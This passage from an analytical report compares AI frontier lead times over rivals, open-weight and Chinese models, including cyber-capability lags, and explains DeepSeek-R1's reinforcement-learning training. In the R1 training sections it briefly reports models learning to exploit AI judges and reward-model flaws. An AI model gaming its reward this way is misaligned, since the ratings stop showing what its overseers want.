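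Money did help Meta recover. It set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, largely started again, and released Muse Spark in April 2026 with 152.56 points. In the year after Llama 4, Meta gained 19.5 points while the frontier gained 14, so the gap shrank from 11.6 points to 6. A company with enough money and chips can apparently get within half a year of the leader, even after a late start or a serious failure, but money and chips have not been enough to keep xAI or Meta level with the leader. The time a recovery takes also matters to anyone who counts on rivals to keep a leader in check. Meta needed a year, which was tolerable at the pace of 2025 but would be much less so if the frontier moved several times faster.

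## Lead times over open-weight and Chinese models

The fastest American rival matched each leading OpenAI model within three and a half months. Open-weight and Chinese models have usually taken longer, about half a year by most measures. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so the open-weight lag is roughly how long a capability remains exclusive to the few companies that sell it. The Chinese lag is the closest available approximation of one state's lead over another.

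### Open-weight models

In 2024, before it had the ECI, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, matched GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Its next estimate, by Luke Emberson in October 2025, put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI usually cites this as three months.

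Llama 3.1-405B helps explain how both estimates could be reasonable. By the time Meta released it, on 23 July 2024, GPT-4 was no longer the frontier. The best model in the world was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 33 days old, and Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1-405B on a par with it. The gap between open and closed models had closed completely, and it stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. The same release therefore gives a lag of 16 months measured from GPT-4 and about one month measured from the best model it had caught up with. (On the ECI, another open-weight model had already caught GPT-4 after 14 months. DeepSeek-V2 had 125 points to GPT-4's 126, a difference too small to be statistically significant.)

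The average of 3.5 months is probably too low, though. Emberson measured the time between the dates when the two groups reached the same ECI score, using only scores that both had reached. This excluded GPT-5's lead, because no open-weight model had matched its score yet. Missing data may also have made the lead look too long in the most recent months, because Epoch AI didn't yet have scores for some new open-weight models that were probably better than the ones it had.

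Jack Edwards and Emberson's day-by-day count, published by Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, or six if the open-weight model has to have the higher score. The increase from three months to four is poor evidence that open-weight models were falling behind, because four months is well within the older estimate's interval and the two averages treat long waits differently. The average score gap also hardly changed, going from 7 ECI points to 8.

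That gap fluctuated considerably over the five months. Based on the scores in Epoch AI's May table, it was 7.7 points on 1 January and fell to 6.0 when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January. By March, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, it had grown to 9.5. By the end of May, it had fallen back to 7.8.

Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why the true lag may be longer than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had no official ECI score, so it could not count towards the frontier.

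The best open-weight models are also too large for an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes a separate estimate, from August 2025, that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. A government or a company can therefore have a capability several months before a hobbyist can run it at home.

### Chinese models

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between January 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It notes that this gap closely resembles the one between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed. On Epoch AI's scores, every new leader among open-weight models from DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024, to May 2026 was Chinese. Chinese developers keep some models closed, but these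 have not been clearly better than the open-weight ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.28 in September 2025, while its open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking from July scored 145.26. Since the end of 2024, the two gaps have therefore mostly been based on the same few models, so citing them as independent findings counts the same evidence twice.

The lead averages three months over open-weight models and seven over Chinese models, for nearly the same period. Some of the difference is real, because in the summer of 2024 an American model, Llama 3.1-405B, kept the open-weight group level with the frontier while Chinese developers were still behind. But much of it probably comes from how the leads were calculated. The open-weight calculation counted a follower as level if the difference was not statistically significant, and it left out leads that had not yet ended. The Chinese calculation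 required a score within one point and counted every day spent waiting for a Chinese model to catch up.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, gets similar figures from its own benchmarks. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model to date but behind the leading American ones. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the eight-month estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model, released on 16 June, at about the level of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

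A six-month lead is long compared with those among American companies, but Kokotajlo's example is of a great power with a 30-year lead in the industrial age. A six-month American lead would give as large an advantage only if events moved about 60 times faster than they did then.

### How a gap of 3% can be a lag of half a year

Press reports tend to give the gap in scores, usually as a percentage, rather than the time lag, and on that measure China seems to have almost caught up. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded in 2026 that the performance gap between the US and China had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's top model was 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals.

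Those figures come from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and a difference of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer. If the leader has 1,500 points, for example, a lead of 2.7% is about 39 points, and people should prefer its answers 56% of the time. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any of these predictions.

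Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes another set of percentages for the gap between US and Chinese AI. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The gap fell to 3% in October, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the lowest on record. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores from LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 81.1 points and Anthropic's model had 83.4. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

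A percentage of a test score at least has a real zero, but it depends heavily on which tests go into the average. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are a good illustration, because the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then less than two months old, comes out very differently on two parts of the same evaluation:

| CAISI's tests | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | Gap as a share of GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
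| Mathematics and science (average of five) | 93.9% | 91.6% | 2.5% |
| Software and cybersecurity (average of four) | 67.6% | 44.4% | 34% |

On the five mathematics and science tests, GLM-5.2 was as close to the frontier as DeepSeek's model was in October, but CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be six months behind overall. It scored near the maximum on most of the five tests, so GPT-5.5 had little room to score higher.

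A small gap can also take a long time to close when few points are left to gain on a test, because scores then rise slowly. If the best score goes from 80% to 85% in a year, a gap of 2.3 points equals about five and a half months of progress. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% figure could therefore be accurate even if China is half a year behind.

Large score gaps can also shrink quickly. In tests that Epoch AI reported in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 less than seven weeks after o1's release. The size of a score gap is therefore a poor guide to how long a lead will last.

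### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that visitors see. K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's broader text ranking, and cost 40% less. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* described K3 as the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking. Until then, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

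Kimi K3's estimated lag depends on the test. Its published scores put it level with models that were seven, 37 and 49 days old, as scaling01 points out, which seemed to support the headline. But the same blogger estimated a lag of about four to six months from the ECI. The ECI covers more kinds of ability than a coding vote on Arena does, so the longer estimates are better evidence about general capability. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI intended to give away, was still a strong model by those estimates. Its lag was a little shorter than Epoch AI's average for China.

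### Cyber capabilities in 2026

Cyber capabilities (finding weaknesses in software and using them to break into networks) deserve separate attention because they can be used directly against rivals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested them since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to 10 months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

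The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, some suited to technically minded beginners and others to experts. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI regards the attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. A model may also get stuck because it can't keep to a long plan, even if it has the technical skill for the next step.

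Other testers have found lags in the same range. *Import AI 452*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 4o4-ai reposted, describes a study that found Z.ai's GLM-5 to be 5.7 months behind. The study judged models by how long their tasks take a human expert. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on a version of the ECI restricted to cyber benchmarks.

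| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | UK AISI, internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Study reported by 4o4-ai | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | UK AISI, short tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | UK AISI, simulated attack | 7 or more |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI, simulated attack | just under 7 |
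| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, cyber benchmarks | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI, cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |

There is no estimate in months of Kimi K3's lag on these tests, but there are scores. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the software behind Chrome into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason for the shortfall.

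Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated attack in one of its 10 attempts, while the most capable American models did so in six or seven out of 10. A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous, but the simulated network had no active defenders, so this result is far from proof that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 look much better than Epoch AI's estimate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was behind only those two among the models that Z.ai tested. One possible explanation is that American companies block some dangerous requests, so Z.ai may have measured their models below their full ability. CAISI and UK AISI tested American models with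 the outer layer of these safeguards switched off, which an outside company presumably can't arrange. Even without this problem, Epoch AI's estimate would be the safer guide because it draws on more than one benchmark.

Some press coverage has treated Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, which covers only cyber capabilities, as a general lag for Chinese AI. Ahmed (2026) did so in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a November article for the technology site Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's latest general figure for open-weight models is four months, from May, although in September it also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

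Ahmed's headline figure of up to nine months is an estimate, not a measurement, of how far Chinese models may fall behind under pressure from export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. The article also cites a September estimate by Mozilla of only three to six months. Its best evidence for a growing gap is that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which is 28% lower, only weeks after other newspapers had reported a gap of 3%. But Fable 5.2 was less than three weeks old at the time. A new leading model widens the score gap immediately, but how much the time lag grows depends on when a Chinese developer matches that model.

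### Trend or fluctuation

Observers have read these figures as evidence of opposite trends. In May 2026, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's chart, on which the American and Chinese lines move apart, with Artificial Analysis's, on which the gap stays about the same. Two months later, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an Indian technology executive, told NDTV that the open-source gap was "collapsing exponentially" and would soon disappear. He had the UK AISI figures in mind, but two figures can't show that a decline is exponential or that it will continue.

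Much of the change in the measured Chinese lag comes from when it is measured. Testers usually evaluate a Chinese model soon after its release, when the lag is at its shortest. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. If no other Chinese model available by 15 June would have done better on CAISI's tests, the lag had grown to more than 10 months by that date. It fell to six months the next day, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Moving the end date of a comparison with April from 15 June to 16 June would therefore change the result from China falling behind to China catching up.

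Estimated lags also vary more between tests than they change over a year. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on two kinds of cyber task and got lags three months apart. Estimates for Kimi K3 range from a week to six months. Because estimates for a single model vary this much, a change of one or two months between figures from different testers can't establish a trend.

The strongest evidence for a real decline in the lag is UK AISI's comparison, because the same institute measured both periods with similar tests. Open-weight models probably got closer to the frontier in cyber capabilities between 2025 and mid-2026. But the recent figure is based on only two models, and UK AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The longer lag that Epoch AI found in October could mean that open-weight models failed to keep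 up with those jumps, but it could equally be due to the different benchmarks.

In general capability, the lead since mid-2024 seems to have fluctuated around roughly half a year. The one clear change came earlier, when GPT-4's long lead ended. Since then the lead has been too irregular, and the methods of measuring it too varied, to support a forecast that it will vanish or that it will reach nine months. A nine-month lead would have a precedent, because no open-weight or Chinese model scored higher than OpenAI's o3 until more than nine months after o3's release.

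When progress speeds up, a steady lag in time produces a wider gap in ability. A follower half a year behind trails by 3 ECI points at the pace of models without reasoning training, about 6 points a year, and by 7 points at a pace of 14 points a year. Chinese and open-weight developers have had to improve more than twice as fast to stay half a year behind, and during that half-year the leader can now do more that they can't.

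## DeepSeek-R1 and the copying of reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best recent test of how long one developer can keep a new method to itself. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 but kept most details of their training secret. Rivals had to work out the method themselves, and the release dates of their models show how long that took.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

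OpenAI's announcement revealed the general method, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. Two charts showed that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose steadily with the amount of computation used for this training and with the amount the model used to answer. OpenAI also published a few complete chains of reasoning, in which the model tried an approach, found a mistake and started again.

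The announcement left out almost everything a rival would need to repeat the work: the learning algorithm, the training problems, the scoring method, the model's size and the amount of computation, which the charts plotted on an axis without numbers. Users saw only a summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full text, which rivals could otherwise have used as training data.

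### The first followers

DeepSeek put a trial version of its reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website on 20 November 2024, 69 days after the release of o1-preview. Alibaba's Qwen team published the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview eight days later. By their developers' figures, both models scored higher than o1-preview on AIME (52.5% and 50.0%, against 44.6%), although QwQ was well behind o1-preview on the science questions of GPQA Diamond.

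On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI presented full-sized reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5. Only DeepSeek released the weights, but both companies published papers on how they had trained their models, so the method was no longer secret.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) described the model's training in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, released alongside the model. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the referees by adding details about its training data and describing the model in less human terms.

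DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek first turned it into an experimental model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each problem, and a program scored the answer by comparing it with the known solution in mathematics or by running the code on test cases in programming. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* explains. A second reward covered the format of the response.

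The program did not grade the reasoning, so DeepSeek needed no human-written examples of good reasoning at this stage. DeepSeek also chose not to have another AI model judge the answers, because a model in a long training run tends to learn to produce wrong answers that such a judge accepts. Relying on checkable answers limited the problems that could be used to train R1-Zero. They included no mathematical proofs, for example, because proofs are difficult to verify automatically.

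The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and the program gives each one a reward, r.
2. The algorithm works out each answer's advantage, A, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average of the group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

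3. Training then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

average over the group of [(new probability ÷ old probability) × A] − β × distance from a reference model

The two probabilities are the model's chances of writing that answer after and before the adjustment. The adjustment makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the ratio (left out here) keeps any single adjustment from being too large. The last term, which has a small weight β, penalizes large differences between the model and an earlier copy of itself.

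Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a base model that already solves hard problems sometimes.

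GRPO's main benefit is saving computation. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's own test on mathematics problems, the older algorithm did nearly as well after careful tuning, so a rival could probably have managed without GRPO by using more computation.

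R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 16 answers to each question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, it rechecked its own work more often, and after about step 8,000 it started using the word "wait" far more. Guo and colleagues say this behaviour emerged without being taught. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at about step 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so some of the change may be due to the higher limit.

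R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1, the version for the public, in four stages:

1. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on several thousand worked solutions. R1-Zero had written the originals, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an additional reward for staying in one language.
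3. It had the resulting model solve a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained V3-Base again on the whole collection.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which combined the checkable rewards with ratings from AI models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used those ratings in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more training the model began to exploit their flaws.

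These stages mainly made the model easier to use. On a test of following instructions, R1 scored 83.3% and R1-Zero 46.6%. On AIME, R1 was 1.9 points better than R1-Zero, and on GPQA Diamond it was 4.3 points worse. A rival that wanted strong mathematical reasoning and didn't care about readable output could have stopped at R1-Zero.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. This training, called distillation, involved no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that the version with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size to which it applied reinforcement learning directly.

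### R1's scores and costs

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. They took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. DeepSeek-V3, in the first column, is the ordinary chat model that DeepSeek made from the same base as R1.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
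| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so R1's lead of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one problem. Across the 10 tests for which the paper gives both scores, each model was ahead on five. R1's largest lead was 2.5 points, on LiveCodeBench, while o1 led by 8.4 points on Aider Polyglot and by almost 17 on SimpleQA. R1 had caught up in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check answers quickly, but it did worse on factual questions and some practical coding. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on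 software engineering because testing each answer takes a long time.

DeepSeek put the cost of the training at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s (512 chips running for just over eight days), training R1 took 41,000 and preparing the examples took 5,000.

The $294,000 total excludes the training of V3-Base, which DeepSeek had earlier put at about $5.6 million on the same assumption. It also excludes preliminary experiments on a smaller model, salaries and chip purchases. Reports that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for $294,000 were therefore misleading, but the figure is a fair guide to what the new method added to the cost. A developer that already had a base model as good as V3 could turn it into a reasoning model for roughly a twentieth of what the base model had cost, if it knew how.

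### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI's lead ranges from five weeks to seven months, depending on which of its models is the starting point and what qualifies as catching up.

| Start of the count | End of the count | Days |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | R1-Lite-Preview, ahead on AIME | 69 |
| o1-preview (12 September 2024) | R1, ahead on the ECI | 130 |
| o1 in ChatGPT (5 December 2024) | R1, level on AIME | 46 |
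| o1 for software developers (17 December 2024) | R1, level on AIME | 34 |
| o1 for software developers (17 December 2024) | Updated R1, within one point on the ECI | 162 |
| o1 for software developers (17 December 2024) | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, ahead on the ECI | 220 |

The ECI results come from the September 2026 edition of the index, in which Epoch AI gives o1-preview 135.77 points, R1 139.72 and o1 142.67. R1 scored about four points above o1-preview and three below o1. The first Chinese model to come within a point of o1 was the updated R1 of 28 May 2025, with 141.97 points. The first to score higher than o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking of 25 July, with 144.77.

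The best estimate of how long a method stays exclusive is the 130 days (4.3 months) from o1-preview to R1. o1-preview was the first public evidence of the method, and R1 was a full-sized model from another company that had it. The four-month minimum in Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China probably also comes from this pair of models. The 69 days from o1-preview to R1-Lite-Preview are a reasonable lower figure, but R1-Lite-Preview was only a trial version, and the evidence for it is mostly a handful of scores from DeepSeek.

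The counts of 34 and 46 days understate the lead. OpenAI published scores for an unfinished version of o1 in September 2024, including 74% on AIME, so it had most of that ability three months before it released the model. By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had also announced o3, which was much stronger than o1. The ECI counts of 162 and 220 days are a better measure of how long Chinese developers took to match o1's general level of ability.

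DeepSeek also released R1 before most American companies released comparable models. On the ECI, no American developer other than OpenAI had a model above o1-preview before R1. Google was very close. Its non-reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on 11 December 2024, scored 135.16, and a version of its reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking released one day after R1 scored 136.19. Google had published an earlier version of Flash Thinking in December, which has no score in the table but might have passed o1-preview before R1 did.

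R1 scored 3.5 points more than Flash Thinking, so its lead over Google's models was larger than the one-day difference suggests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, ranked second to OpenAI on this index for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Anthropic was slower than DeepSeek to release a reasoning model, but it took less time to match o1, the best one on the market. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after 69 days, three months before the updated R1 did.

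All these counts start with a public release, but OpenAI may have had the method to itself for longer. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the company had a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Later press reports suggested that Q* was an early form of the method behind o1. If so, OpenAI had at least the beginnings of that method about 14 months before R1 was released.

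### Small replications

Researchers with very little money reproduced parts of R1 after its release. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues announced TinyZero four days after R1 came out. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For less than $30 worth of computation, the model learned to try a combination, check it and try another, but only for this kind of puzzle. The smallest model they tried, with half a billion weights, never learned to do more than guess, as one would expect if a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from its rewards.

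Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, at Stanford and elsewhere, published s1 a week later. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Inserting the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop made it continue and sometimes correct itself. s1 solved 56.7% of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview, but was clearly behind o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. It reproduced the effect in one of OpenAI's two charts, in which accuracy rises with the time spent on an answer, but not the reinforcement learning, because the reasoning it was trained on came from Google's model.

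Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the most ambitious project, Open-R1, in late January 2025. DeepSeek had released R1's weights but not its training data or training code, and Open-R1 aimed to recreate both. The plan was to repeat the distillation first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally the whole sequence of stages. The project's main results came from the first step. It published 220,000 mathematics solutions written by R1, and later a small distilled model about as good as DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

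None of these projects produced a model as good as R1 from scratch. All of them started with somebody else's base model, usually one of Alibaba's, and s1 and Open-R1 also copied the reasoning of an existing reasoning model. They are good evidence that some of the ability can be reproduced very cheaply once a developer has a strong base model and a reasoning model to copy, but much weaker evidence about whether a small group could have been second to OpenAI.

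### How much was independent discovery

R1's lag of 130 days is a good guide to future leads only if a follower could work out the next method as quickly, perhaps with fewer hints. Much of R1 seems to have been DeepSeek's own work. Its researchers had published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. R1-Lite-Preview came out only ten weeks after o1-preview, which is very little time to build such a model from nothing, so DeepSeek was probably already working on something similar before OpenAI's announcement.

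DeepSeek is very unlikely to have copied o1's reasoning directly, because OpenAI hid it. V3-Base's training data also ends in July 2024, before o1-preview came out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in that data contained many answers from earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is fairly strong evidence of independent discovery, since OpenAI had little to gain from it.

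Moonshot AI's paper on Kimi k1.5 described a broadly similar training method on the same day. Many outside researchers had guessed that o1 used something more elaborate, such as searching a tree of possible solutions or rewarding every step of the reasoning. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both got results close to o1's without doing either. The two companies may have arrived at the same simple method because it was the natural next step once base models were good enough. But both had also read OpenAI's announcement, which said that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning and included examples of its reasoning as one long text.

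Most plausibly, DeepSeek worked out the details itself, and o1 made it much more confident that the effort would succeed. DeepSeek also gained confidence from its own tests, as it tried the method on a smaller model first and scaled it up after promising results. Keeping the details secret therefore seems to have gained OpenAI a few months at most. Hiding the method's existence might have gained it more time, but OpenAI couldn't sell o1 without revealing that such a model was possible. A developer that used a new kind of model only for its own research would not have to reveal that it was possible, and its method could stay exclusive for much longer than 130 days.

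## Whether published scores show the real gap

All the leads discussed so far rest on published scores for released models, and developers have some control over both the scores and the releases. They can prepare a model for a well-known test, which makes followers look closer than they are if followers do more of it than the leader does. A leader can also keep its best model unreleased, which hides part of its advantage. Some other errors make the gap look too wide.

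### Public and private benchmarks

Even if a public benchmark's questions never enter a model's training data, a developer can write practice tasks that closely resemble them. That is much harder with a held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public.

In 2026, a group that runs its own private benchmark compared 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted how many months after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each one. This gave about 110 usable data points. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to 10 months on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

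The two sets have no benchmark in common, so their agreement makes the trend more believable. The size of the private lag is less certain, because several features of the data probably lengthen it:

- People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so they use outside hosting companies. These hosts sometimes run a model with subtle faults that lower its scores.
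- Scores vary by luck, and the first model over a threshold tends to be a lucky one. Most benchmarks include more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early.
- OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, and companies that sell closed models can see ARC-AGI puzzles when testers send them in. Either could raise the closed models' scores on tests that count as private.
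- All three of the benchmarks that the group classed as reasoning tests are private. Open-weight models may simply be weaker at that kind of reasoning, whether or not the questions are secret.

The counting method lengthens both lags. Suppose closed models crossed three thresholds 10, seven and four months ago, and a new open-weight model now passes all three at once. The method records all three intervals, which average seven months, although the new model is as good as a closed model only four months old. The counting method can't explain why the private lag is longer than the public one, but it makes eight to 10 months too high for comparison with Epoch AI's figures.

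Two further weaknesses could bias the results, though it is unclear in which direction. Developers reported many of the 2023 and 2024 scores for their own models, which makes the early part of the trend unreliable. The group also used Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, to judge whether an untested model would probably have crossed a threshold first, which would make the data point unusable. The group overruled Claude several times, always to include a data point that Claude had rejected.

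Developers outside China also train towards benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about Z.ai's model of August 2026, calls this the industry standard and says that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. If every developer trained towards benchmarks equally, the scores would all be too high but the lags would be about right. But a follower is behind on more benchmarks, so it has more reason to train towards them.

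### DeepSeek V4 Pro on its developer's tests and on CAISI's

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that the model had an eight-month lag. It noted that on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper compared V4 with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and put the lag at three to six months, not two. DeepSeek and the government therefore disagreed by a few months, less than the gap between two and eight suggests.

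CAISI's scores show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software engineering, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems, public) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
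| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics competitions (average, public) | 96% | 94% | 98% |

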